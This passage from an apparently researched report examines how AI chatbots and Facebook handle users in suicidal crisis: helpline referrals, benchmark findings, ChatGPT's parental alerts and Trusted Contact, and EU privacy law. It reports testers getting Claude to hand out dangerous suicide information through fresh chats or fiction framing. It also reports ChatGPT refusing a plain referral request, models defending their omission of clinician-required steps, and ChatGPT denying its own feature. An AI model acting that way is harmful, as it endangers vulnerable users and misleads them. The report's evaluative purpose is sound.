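The protocol has a separate section on concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as reports from users or third parties. Anthropic states that it has internal procedures for these cases and assesses how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is. These are sensible criteria, similar to what a crisis counsellor would want to know, but Anthropic doesn't explain in this section what happens after the assessment.

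Suppose a woman finds her brother's conversation on his laptop and writes to Anthropic that he plans to kill himself tonight. The protocol sets no deadline for a reply and lists no actions that might follow. She can't tell whether staff would be reading reports at that hour, or whether anyone would message her brother, restrict his account or call an ambulance. If she assumes the company will handle it, she may lose time she could have spent calling 988 or driving to his flat.

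Anthropic could publish how quickly someone reads an urgent report and what it will not do in response, though it may have good reasons to keep some details private. Cases differ, and a published list of responses could invite malicious reports. But a reporting channel is little reassurance by itself. When Allan Brooks reported serious harm to OpenAI, he received advice on changing ChatGPT's settings.

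### What other companies disclose about referral

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of the main AI companies in February 2026. Nearly all had some policy on suicide and self-harm, but few clearly documented how they detect and respond to a crisis.

| Company | What it had disclosed by February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A classifier that triggers a crisis banner |
| Google | A redirect to crisis resources when a prompt is very likely to involve suicide or self-harm |
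| OpenAI | Empathic replies, grounding exercises and access to crisis hotlines |
| Meta | For its Llama models, a classifier that other developers can use to block replies or show banners |
| xAI | A ban on promoting or facilitating self-harm; crisis resources that reportedly appear inconsistently |

Meta has the same problem as Claude in other companies' apps, because the company that makes the model supplies a tool and each developer decides whether to switch it on. xAI's policy mostly restricts what Grok can produce, so Grok could follow it and still not give a suicidal user a helpline number. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, didn't mention self-harm in its terms of use.

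Google's approach makes sure that a person whose message triggers the filter sees a crisis line, but the filter can also block harmless questions. In a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, which Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, Gemini did not directly answer a question about how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. More strangely, ChatGPT declined to answer directly when the researchers asked for the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, which is a request for a referral.

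OpenAI has since retrained ChatGPT, partly to guide people toward real-world support. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an improvement, but the result combines referral with the company's other criteria for a good reply, so it doesn't show how often users in crisis received a working helpline number.

### Whether chatbots give people a usable helpline

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and finalised a separate checklist for each conversation, averaging about ten items. Three AI judges then decided which items the model's final reply satisfied. Nix (2026) reported on the study for TIME on October 9, 2026, in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*.

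The study's most widely repeated figure was 35.3 percent. This was the share of conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis but missed at least one of the steps that the clinicians had specified for getting help, out of all the conversations where it fully recognised the crisis. A reply that gave the 988 hotline number but left out another required step would count as a miss. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, misread the figure as meaning that in about 35 percent of the test conversations, the model recognised that the user was suicidal and still didn't direct them to a hotline.

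Rein and colleagues looked more closely at 200 of these conversations. In 77 percent, the user was given a named crisis line or emergency service, and in only 5.5 percent was the user given no route to human help at any point. If users were given such a route in all the conversations without a missed step, about 2 percent of recognised crises (5.5 percent of 35.3 percent) ended with no referral of any kind, and about 8 percent without a named crisis line or emergency service.

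This is much better than the headlines suggested, but the estimate leaves out conversations where the model didn't fully recognise the crisis. A more worrying finding is that in 21 percent of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of its final reply. Someone who ignored a helpline number at the start might have been ready to use it by the end.

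The median model satisfied 70.3 percent of the items about resources, weighted by importance, and the best satisfied 86.6 percent. The weaker models seem capable of including most of what they left out. When the researchers showed models a reply that met an item they had missed, the models could usually tell that it did, but they still preferred their own reply. In 39.4 percent of the cases about resources, they argued that leaving the item out had been right. Developers may therefore be able to close much of the gap with training, if they agree with the clinicians about what a good reply contains.

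The scores should be read with some caution. Longer replies tended to score higher because they have room to satisfy more items, but a person in crisis may not read 700 words. The researchers also tested the models through an API, so the scores cover only the models' text. On Claude.ai, a banner might have supplied a helpline number that the reply lacked.

The study also found that Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in 7.5 percent of conversations, which could leave a user of another company's app without a response. This happened in 34.2 percent of conversations with an escalating, agitated user, but in only 0.8 percent of those about planning a suicide. A filter was evidently blocking the replies, though Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model. Fable 5.1 seemed better overall, but only because it answered more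 often. Where both versions replied, it scored slightly lower.

Chatbots performed worse with simulated teenagers in an earlier study, published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes how the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers in 75 conversations with 25 popular chatbots. General-purpose chatbots failed to refer the supposed teenager to appropriate resources in about 25 percent of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse. The 25 percent figure includes scenarios about sexual assault and substance use as well as suicidal crises. The researchers didn't test how clinicians would have handled the same conversations.

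A helpline number also has to work where the user is. In December 2025 Robert Hart, a journalist in London, tested chatbots for The Verge by telling them he was struggling and needed a helpline. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave him British services, while several others first offered American ones. One person's test can't show how often chatbots make this mistake, but it is serious because the American number 988 doesn't connect from a British phone. A directory matched to the user's location, like ThroughLine's, should prevent the mistake in the banner even when the model's reply gives an American number.

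Common Sense Media tested Claude in early 2026 with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17 and judged its referrals favourably. Claude showed a panel from which the user could call or text 988 without leaving the app, and it kept pointing to real-world help when testers changed the subject or pushed back. When one tester described serious psychosis and refused to get help, Claude named the problem directly and held its position.

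After testers disclosed suicidal thoughts, Claude refused to give them dangerous information, but they could often get it by opening a new chat, even with Claude's memory features switched on. Framing the request as fiction could also get Claude to provide it. Anthropic's classifier is supposed to flag fiction about suicide, so the banner may still appear, but showing a helpline number doesn't undo the harm of giving the information.

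Common Sense Media also criticised Claude for asking follow-up questions in the vast majority of exchanges, because it thinks a chatbot should quickly refer users to people who can help. Other evaluators would mark Claude down for ending the conversation. In a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, four licensed mental health professionals listed an invitation to keep talking among five signs of a safe reply, and found that few models offered one. Both views have merit, and much depends on the question. "Is there someone who could sit with you while you call?" keeps the conversation going and also moves the person toward help, while "What else has been on your mind?" only keeps it going.

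### Whether people call

All of these tests stop when the helpline number appears on the screen. What happens after that matters more, but there is little public evidence about it. According to Voss, Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line is unsure who follows through on a chatbot's referral and whether the handoff works.

Search engines and social platforms have shown helpline notices for over a decade, but their experience doesn't settle whether the notices help people. Companies can count clicks but usually can't tell whether someone then called the helpline, stayed on the line or felt any better.

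The most useful experiment comes from an app run by Koko, where people in distress supported one another. In 2019 Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock published a randomised trial of users whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8 percent said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app referred them to. Those who held back most often said that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

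Some of the users also went through a short automated exchange meant to address whatever was putting them off contacting a crisis service. A few hours later, the researchers asked whether they had contacted one. Those who had received the exchange were 23 percent more likely to say they had. That is a relative increase, so if 20 in every 100 people would have made contact anyway, the exchange would raise the number to about 25. Only 41.3 percent of participants answered the follow-up, and the researchers relied on self-reports. Morris had also co-founded Koko. Even so, the trial is better evidence than a count of clicks, and it suggests that how a chatbot refers someone to a crisis service can change whether they contact it.

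Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study of adolescents with depression or anxiety in which warm handoffs were significantly more effective than electronic referrals at getting them into care. Even after talking to a Lifeline counsellor, fewer than half of callers followed through on a referral to health care. A banner involves no human contact, so even fewer people might act on it. However, texting 988 is free and takes a minute, while seeing a therapist may require insurance and a wait of several weeks.

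Some people decline to call a helpline because they fear the police or a forced hospital stay, distrust institutions, or feel ashamed. Someone who chose a chatbot because it isn't a person may also feel rejected when told to call a person.

Anthropic's help page addresses several of these worries by explaining that users can contact a helpline anonymously and before they reach breaking point, and that helplines generally won't contact family unless there is an immediate, serious safety risk. These are good answers, but someone in crisis has to open a help page to find them. The Koko trial suggests putting them in the conversation. If a user dismisses the banner, Claude could ask what makes calling hard and respond to that reason. Someone afraid of the police needs an honest account of when counsellors involve them, while someone who can't face speaking may only need to know that they can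 text.

Anthropic is well placed to test whether a banner that also addresses common fears would lead more people to try contacting a helpline. The present banner links to a version of ThroughLine's directory made for Claude users, so ThroughLine could presumably count visitors without learning who they are or what they wrote. Anthropic could show each version to a different group of users and publish how many in each group opened a chat or tapped a number. The count would miss anyone who dialled from another phone, but it would still show which version led more people to try.

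## Human review and alerts to parents and trusted contacts in ChatGPT

A crisis banner relies on the user to contact someone. Since autumn 2025, OpenAI has also had a system for some teenagers who use ChatGPT in which trained staff read conversations that its software flags for self-harm and may alert a parent. In May 2026, the company introduced a similar opt-in feature for adults, Trusted Contact, which lets a user name one person who may receive an alert.

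This was new for OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that earlier in 2025 its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. In August, the company described human review only for threats against other people.

### How an alert reaches a parent

OpenAI can alert a parent only if the parent's account is linked to the teenager's. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), an overview of its safeguards, explains that a parent needs the teenager's permission to create the link. The parent can then manage some settings, such as Quiet Hours, but by default can't see the teenager's conversations.

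Software looks for signs of self-harm, and trained reviewers then examine what it finds. If there are possible signs of serious self-harm, OpenAI may notify the parent. It promises to share only the information that "parents or emergency responders" need to protect the teenager. The overview doesn't explain when the company would contact responders instead of a parent, or what it would do if the parent didn't answer.

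A teenager can refuse to link their account with a parent's or unlink it later, though OpenAI said when it launched the controls that it would notify the parent of the unlinking. Neither option lets the teenager object to a particular alert. The overview doesn't mention warning the teenager before an alert is sent, or giving them a chance to explain that telling this parent would make things worse. A 13-year-old whose parent pays for the phone may also find it hard to refuse the link in the first place.

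### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI first promised a similar feature for adults in early September 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company wanted to launch as many of its planned improvements as possible that year. But OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) still described the feature as coming soon in late February, and the rollout began on May 7.

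OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user can name one adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver, as their trusted contact in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature is inactive until they do. If they decline, the user can ask someone else.

If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to reach out to that person first and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team then reviews the case. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message by email, by text or in the app. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to expert advice on having that conversation. It contains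 no transcript or details of the chat.

| | Parental alerts | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the alert | The parent with the linked account | One adult whom the user chose |
| How the user consents | Gives permission for the link | Turns the feature on and names the person |
| Warning before an alert | None described in OpenAI's overview | ChatGPT says it may notify the contact |
| How the user can withdraw | Undoes the link, and the parent finds out | Removes or changes the contact in settings |
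| What the recipient learns | What OpenAI thinks is needed to protect the teenager | That self-harm came up, without details |

The warning to the user is the best part of the design. Lifeline counsellors must similarly seek a person's cooperation at imminent risk before acting without it. A user who texts their sister before the reviewers have finished has made the contact themselves, and can explain what is wrong far better than an automated message can.

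A user who is told that ChatGPT may notify their sister might wait for her to call. If the reviewers then decide against an alert, she may not know that anything is wrong, and the user may conclude that she doesn't care. Allan Brooks's experience shows how much a person in distress can rely on a promise of escalation, and such a person could easily miss the word "may." OpenAI doesn't mention telling the user what the reviewers decided. It also doesn't explain whether a user can stop the alert by removing the contact during the review.

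OpenAI aims to review these cases in under an hour, but doesn't report in the announcement how often its reviewers meet that target. Although an hour is quick for a written review, it is slow for someone in immediate danger. A Lifeline counsellor asks within minutes whether the caller has done anything to harm themselves today. The hour also doesn't include the time the contact takes to see the message, which may arrive while they are asleep. Trusted Contact is therefore better suited to someone whose condition is getting worse over days than to someone who has begun a suicide attempt.

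It also covers only part of what counts as an acute crisis. The announcement refers to self-harm throughout and doesn't mention psychosis or mania. A visit from a friend might greatly help a manic user, but OpenAI describes nothing that would trigger an alert unless the user talks about harming themselves.

### What happened when testers posed as teenagers

Common Sense Media tested the parental alerts through its Youth AI Safety Institute, whose funders include some of the companies it evaluates. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on October 7, 2026, covers more than 4,000 prompts. Researchers ran a set of tests in July and early August, then repeated it after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18. With that launch, OpenAI had promised to add alerts related to eating disorders.

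According to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the testers created more than a dozen accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account before starting any conversation. They then posed as teenagers in crisis and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, in some cases for up to an hour (Fried, *Not safe for kids*, 2026). None of the new accounts produced an alert.

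Some alerts did arrive on other accounts, but only on ones with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in total. Counting the conversations that deserved an alert would give a fairer rate than counting prompts, because a single conversation contains many prompts and a parent would need only one alert about it. The result for the new accounts is easier to interpret, because more than a dozen simulated teenagers talked openly about these subjects and no parent received an alert.

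The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. This would be a bad rule for a teenager who opens a new account during a crisis. But the testers could see only whether an alert arrived, and a missing alert can have several causes. The software may not have flagged the conversation. Reviewers may have read it and decided it didn't meet their threshold, since OpenAI intends the alerts for "limited high-risk situations" and not for every mention of suicide. Or the accounts may not have been properly connected.

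OpenAI's spokesperson gave NPR the last of these explanations, saying that a link takes several hours to become active and that the researchers hadn't waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no notifications. He didn't say how many, so it's unclear how many accounts support the strongest version of the finding.

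If OpenAI is right, the delay is a problem because parents are most likely to link accounts just after something has frightened them, and the alerts wouldn't work that night. Siegel called the activation period "new information", which suggests that people who had linked more than a dozen accounts didn't know about it, so a worried parent could hardly be expected to know. OpenAI could largely fix this by showing on the parent's screen that alerts are not active yet.

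The company could also settle most of the dispute with its own records, which should show when each test account's link became active, whether the software flagged anything and what the reviewers decided. The company would need a better classifier if the software failed to flag the conversation, or a different threshold or better training if reviewers rejected the flag.

The testers also checked whether ChatGPT referred the supposed teenagers to outside help. After the August launch, it missed more than one in four of the referrals they thought necessary, so some users could get neither a helpline nor an alert. According to Fried, OpenAI responded that data from far more users show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period. This could be true even if the testers are right, because an increase doesn't show how many teenagers who needed a hotline still didn't see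 one. Siegel did say that ChatGPT's answers in crisis situations had generally become shorter and better in substance.

Chakarian writes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI released its first report on teen use at around the same time. A company can answer the testers with a report only if the report gives the number of linked accounts, conversations flagged on them and alerts sent, and the time each alert took.

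Alerts that rarely arrive may be worse than no alerts. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that parents who take the announcements at face value will hear that "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble". Such parents may take silence as good news and ask fewer questions. A mother who sees her son withdrawing from his friends but has had no alert might decide to leave him alone for another week.

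Teenagers who register as adults have even less protection. OpenAI estimates users' ages from several signals, which can take up to two weeks. During that time, it gives them some extra content protections. In repeated tests over many days, the institute's adult-registered accounts never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Even if the accounts had switched, OpenAI could not have alerted a parent unless the family had linked accounts.

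### How few adults may have named someone

Trusted Contact works only for users who turn it on, and many may never learn that it exists. In September 2026, NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee found that she, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. A colleague then signed up for ChatGPT for the first time, and nothing in the setup mentioned the feature. When they asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot suggested they might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after Chatterjee insisted that she meant ChatGPT.

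The company was also still working on adding the feature to ChatGPT's voice mode. This gap matters because someone who feels too upset to type may well prefer to speak.

OpenAI told NPR that when a user shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress in a typed conversation, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a trusted contact. This reaches people who need the feature, but it may be too late to help in the current crisis. The invited person has up to a week to accept, and OpenAI can't alert them until they do. If a user names a friend at midnight and the friend doesn't read the email until the next afternoon, the feature can't protect the user that night. ChatGPT would do better to suggest messaging the friend immediately and leave the setup for later.

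Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist whose support groups liked the idea of naming a contact in advance, tried the setup and found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder to follow for someone who was very upset. Holly Wilcox, who directs the suicide prevention centre at the Johns Hopkins public health school, said that ideally OpenAI would offer the feature to all users before an emergency. This would be easy to do when people create an account, just as patients name an emergency contact on a doctor's form.

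The number of people who have signed up is unknown. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact, and it had earlier described families' use of parental controls as "encouraging engagement", but it gave no figures for either. Its announcements of the two features also omit how many alerts have gone out and how many flags the reviewers rejected. Sign-up numbers matter a good deal because people have to turn the feature on. If one in a hundred of the roughly 1.2 million weekly users who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in 2025 had an active contact, the feature would cover only 12,000 of them. The true share could be higher or lower.

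An adult who hasn't set up a trusted contact depends on the chatbot's replies and the helpline notices. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes supportive replies and referrals for users at risk of self-harm, but says that users who plan violence face enforcement, including loss of access. When NPR asked ChatGPT what happens if someone at serious risk hasn't set up the trusted contact feature, it answered, correctly this time, that it couldn't notify anyone for them.

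### The people who read the conversations

OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team of specially trained people. It doesn't say in its announcement how many there are, how they are trained, whether they work around the clock, or which languages they read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

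That account is hard to reconcile with a review in under an hour, but the two may describe different kinds of review. OpenAI set its target for alerts to trusted contacts, which involve only users who have named someone. The company could review those cases first while other flagged conversations wait for days. If so, meeting the target depends partly on low enrollment, and offering Trusted Contact to every new user would require many more reviewers. This might be one reason to promote it slowly, though OpenAI hasn't said so.

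Deciding whether to send an alert is difficult because the reviewer can read what someone typed but can't hear their voice or ask them questions. If the conversation stops in the middle, the user may have fallen asleep or come to harm. An unnecessary alert may expose a private thought to a friend, but withholding one may leave someone alone in danger. Reviewers who make this choice many times a day also have to read the conversations closely, which probably wears them down.

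Reviewers also seem to learn little about whether their decisions were right. Lifeline centres have to check what happened after every dispatch, but OpenAI's announcement describes no way for a parent or friend to report what they found. OpenAI could ask the recipient a single question a day later. The answers would help it adjust its threshold for sending alerts, and might also spare reviewers from always wondering what happened.

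Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked internal documents that people besides these reviewers read ChatGPT users' prompts, some with sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. That work doesn't lead to an alert, but a user who discloses suicidal thoughts may not know whether a stranger will read them, or whether that stranger is supposed to help. OpenAI could explain to users, in one place, who may read a conversation and what each reader can do about it.

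### Whether other companies alert anyone

Other companies have disclosed little that is similar. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz listed measures for Google, Meta and xAI, but none was an alert to a relative or friend. Anthropic's written protocol for Claude doesn't mention such alerts either. Since Claude.ai is only for adults, Anthropic would have less use for parental alerts, but it could offer something like Trusted Contact.

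In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email showing parents how long their teenager spent on the platform and which characters they talked to most. A parent might notice from it that a child was up every night talking to the same character, but the email left out what they discussed and wasn't designed to report a crisis.

### What an alert can do, and for whom

The main argument for alerts is that contact with other people protects against suicide. The head of the American Psychological Association, which advised OpenAI on Trusted Contact, makes this argument in the company's announcement, and none of the clinicians NPR interviewed disputed it. But the finding is about relationships in general, and a brief message from a company is a very small part of a relationship.

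The nearest experiment to OpenAI's trusted contacts is a trial in which the psychologist Cheryl King and colleagues asked adolescents in hospital for suicide risk to nominate adults who would support them. The adults had a training session and weekly phone calls from staff for three months. When the researchers checked death records 11 to 14 years later, 2 of the 223 adolescents in the nominated-supporter group had died of any cause, compared with 13 of the 225 who had received usual care. The numbers of deaths are small, and the trial had found little effect on suicidal thoughts in the first year, but the result is a good reason to take nominated supporters seriously. It also suggests that OpenAI's version is missing sustained coaching, since a trusted contact gets a link to advice instead.

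Choosing a trusted contact in advance is valuable in itself because it lets users decide, while they are well, who should know about a crisis, as with a psychiatric advance directive. The invitation may also start a conversation that would otherwise never have happened. Some people find it hard to ask a friend because it means admitting that they might one day need help.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025, before ChatGPT could alert parents or trusted contacts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how she confided for months in a ChatGPT therapist called Harry. Her parents, best friend and human therapist didn't know how bad things were, and the therapist didn't know she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it.

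A therapist's duty to act when a patient's life is in danger didn't help her, because she hadn't told her therapist she was suicidal. The only warning was in the chat. An alert to her best friend might have reached someone who loved her and would have acted. But she would have had to name that friend beforehand, and she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from the people she might have named. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others.

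Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Those who have never told anyone about these thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact when a chatbot suggests it. She doubted that a chatbot could replace a trained clinician in helping a patient choose a contact, but she still saw the feature as another chance for human support.

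Other users may have nobody to name. In Pulitzer Center's *Webinar On-Demand* (2026), the journalist Patricia Clarke said that many of the people in her investigation had turned to a companion chatbot during an acute crisis, after a divorce or breakup. These users may have just lost the person they would have chosen. If they named a partner months ago and forgot to change the setting, the alert will go to their ex. ChatGPT could ask users every few months whether they want to keep the same contact. For users with no one to name, a company could let a crisis line or local support service be the contact, with the user's consent. That would require an agreement with the service and money for its staff.

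An alert to a parent could put some teenagers in more danger, such as a girl whose father hits her or a boy whose parents would throw him out for being gay. Leaving out the transcript gives some protection, but a parent who learns that self-harm came up can demand to see the phone. A crisis counsellor can ask a young person which adult it would be safe to tell, but a teenager on ChatGPT can't name an aunt or a teacher because Trusted Contact is only for adults. OpenAI could let teenagers add a second adult, and it could instruct reviewers to look for signs that home is unsafe before they write to a parent.

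Fear of an alert could also stop people from telling ChatGPT that they are in crisis. Many people already worry that contacting 988 will bring the police or a hospital stay. An alert to a parent is much milder, but a teenager may dread it just as much. Some people confide in chatbots because a chatbot doesn't tell anyone. If they keep quiet or move to a service without alerts, OpenAI loses the chance to respond without anyone else gaining it. The risk is smaller for adults because those who don't want alerts can choose not to enrol.

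No public data show how often either feature keeps people from confiding in ChatGPT. OpenAI could learn more about this than anyone else by prominently offering Trusted Contact to a random half of new adult users. It could compare how many users in each half disclose suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, and later ask both groups whether they had talked to someone they know. Fewer disclosures in the group offered the feature would be a warning sign, unless more of those users were talking to someone they know instead.

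Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports that Altman has said OpenAI relies on expert guidance and that the experts are unsure how best to handle such crises. Reiley rejected that answer and wants the company to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. With safeguards for the families and for other people mentioned in the chats, researchers could check how often these users had named someone who might have helped, and how long before each death an alert could have gone out.

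## Facebook's suicide detection and the law on privacy and consent

Facebook combined software flags, human review and calls for outside help years before OpenAI did. In March 2017 it announced that it was using artificial intelligence to find posts that suggested suicide risk. It extended the system to most countries outside the European Union that November. Staff read the flagged posts and, if the danger looked imminent, could ask local emergency services to check on the person. Unlike users of ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, Facebook users did not opt in.

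### How the software chose posts

People could already report a friend's worrying post, but many posts went unreported or reached Facebook too late. The engineers first tried a list of phrases associated with suicide, but it also flagged posts from people complaining that they had so much homework they wanted to kill themselves.

Facebook then trained a classifier on posts that users had reported, using reviewers' decisions as the correct answers. According to Facebook (2018), an early version split each post into short runs of words. It raised the score for runs that were more common in posts judged suicidal and lowered it for those more common in the others. Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, attributes the main improvement to a better choice of negative examples. Most Facebook posts look nothing like a suicidal one, so they did little to help the classifier with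 difficult cases. Posts that a friend had reported and a reviewer had cleared were much more useful, because many contained the same words as suicidal posts without the intent.

A second classifier scored the comments. Replies such as "Tell me where you are" were more common under posts from people in imminent danger, while "I'm here for you" tended to appear under less urgent posts. Another algorithm combined these scores with details such as the time of day and the day of the week, and sent high-scoring posts to reviewers. Facebook also used AI to decide the order in which reviewers saw flagged posts, according to Fox 5 DC's *Facebook turns to AI to help prevent suicides* (2017).

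If a reviewer thought someone might be at risk, Facebook showed that person a helpline number and suggested contacting a friend. A specialised team reviewed the most serious cases again and decided whether to request a wellness check, in which police or other responders visit someone to see if they are safe. MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) reported that Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, said AI also helped gather clues about where the person was.

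A chatbot company could copy most of this, but not the part that relies on friends. Facebook called friends' reports and comments its strongest signal, and nobody comments on a conversation with ChatGPT. The chatbot company has many more of the person's own words. However, someone who writes to a chatbot may have chosen not to tell other people, unlike most people who post the same words on Facebook.

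### What Facebook counted

Facebook said in November 2017 that responders had checked on people more than 100 times in the previous month after its software detected suicidal intent (Fortune, 2017). By September 2018, Card put the total at over 1,000. In November 2018, Davis said there had been 3,500 reports in the past year, or about ten a day, not counting cases that began with a user's report. The last two numbers are hard to reconcile unless the September figure was out of date or the company was counting something different.

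From August to October 2020, software detected more than 80 percent of the American accounts that Facebook referred to local organisations or emergency services, according to *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020). Adam Mosseri runs Instagram, which Facebook's parent company, Meta, also owns.

None of these figures shows how many of the people were in danger. When MPR News reported on the system, Facebook would not release its accuracy rate or say how many of the 3,500 cases had been real emergencies. Its published accounts also do not include how many people in danger the software missed, how many visits ended in a forced hospital stay, or whether anyone was hurt.

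A Facebook spokeswoman told the physician and law professor Mason Marks that the company usually didn't learn the outcome when first responders checked on a user, because they usually keep it confidential. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, Marks points out that the software may have learned to predict what users and moderators perceive as suicide risk, since Facebook trained it on reviewers' decisions and not on what later happened to people. If the reviewers consistently overlooked a certain kind of despair, the classifier would probably overlook it too, and the company's quality checks might not reveal the problem.

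### The critics and Facebook's reply

Marks compares Facebook's programme with research in which hospitals use AI to predict suicide attempts from medical records. An ethics board has to approve such research before it starts, and researchers publish their results. Facebook had an internal ethics board but decided which projects the board reviewed. Hospitals mostly kept their models out of clinical decisions because the models made errors, while Facebook was already acting on its model's flags every day.

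In February 2019, Ian Barnett and John Torous praised Facebook's aims in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* but argued that the company should meet the standards of clinical research, including review by outside experts and informed consent. CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns* quotes Torous saying that the average user might not even realise the screening was happening. Marks went further in The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019), concluding that Facebook should do less of this monitoring because the risks were high and the benefits unclear. He worried about what can happen when the police arrive, and he also worried that fear of a visit would stop people talking openly about suicide.

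Facebook replied that experts agreed it was important to get help to people quickly, and that it was committed to being more open. It also said that looking for suicidal content did not amount to collecting health data, because the software didn't assess a person's mental health or overall risk. Davis told MPR News that publishing too many details could let people "play games with the system".

Davis's argument is a reasonable one for keeping the exact triggers private, since someone could use them to avoid detection. It doesn't justify withholding the accuracy rate, because knowing that, say, one in five flags is correct wouldn't help anyone evade the classifier. The critics overstated the secrecy in one respect, since Facebook's engineers described the classifier's design in some detail. Outsiders still lacked evidence that it worked and the criteria for calling the police.

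Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, calls the case for regulating Facebook's tool like medicine misguided and alarmist. If the system is already saving people, waiting for clinical evidence could lead to deaths, and a rule that burdens companies that look for people in danger may discourage them from looking. But Facebook could have let outside researchers study the programme while it was running, for example by asking some police forces to report what they found without naming anyone.

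### Why the European Union was different

Facebook didn't explain in 2017 why it was leaving the EU out of its suicide detection. A spokesperson told VICE News only that the issue was sensitive, while a legal expert pointed to Europe's stricter rules on health information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect the following May.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. It also puts health data, including data about mental health, in a "special category" that companies may not use unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that this category also covers data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. A note in a company's system that a user may be suicidal would therefore very likely qualify, even if the company says it isn't making a diagnosis.

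In early 2019, Facebook told Ireland's data protection regulator that it wanted to bring the full system to the EU, including alerts to police and voluntary organisations. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) describes the regulator's concerns about the legal basis and about safeguards for special category data. Facebook wanted to rely on a public interest exception, and the regulator suggested that it first consult public health authorities across Europe. *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* (Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool as banned in the EU, but the regulator describes a pause. Helen Dixon, then the commissioner, told The Journal (*'Needed further thinking'*, 2021) that the project needed more analysis and that Facebook had accepted this.

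In late 2020, Facebook proposed using the software in the EU only to enforce its content rules, and the regulator had no significant concerns. The software could then make posts about suicide less visible, and could delete posts it rated very likely to break the rules without anyone at the company reading them. It couldn't send posts to a person who might offer help. An Instagram executive told the Gibraltar Chronicle that regulators might consider that a "mental health assessment".

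This follows from how the GDPR works, though it seems perverse. The law regulates each purpose for using personal data separately, and sending a stranger's name to the police affects that person far more than hiding a post does. Mosseri's complaint was also fair, since the restriction made it harder to connect people in the EU with help.

In April 2022, Mosseri reported that Meta had begun sending flagged posts from the UK to reviewers. The reviewers could contact emergency services, as they already did everywhere else outside the EU. The change followed talks with the British health department and data protection regulator. Britain had kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so rules similar to the EU's can evidently allow human review. He said Meta still hoped to reach a similar arrangement with its lead regulator in the EU.

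### Which exceptions a chatbot company could use

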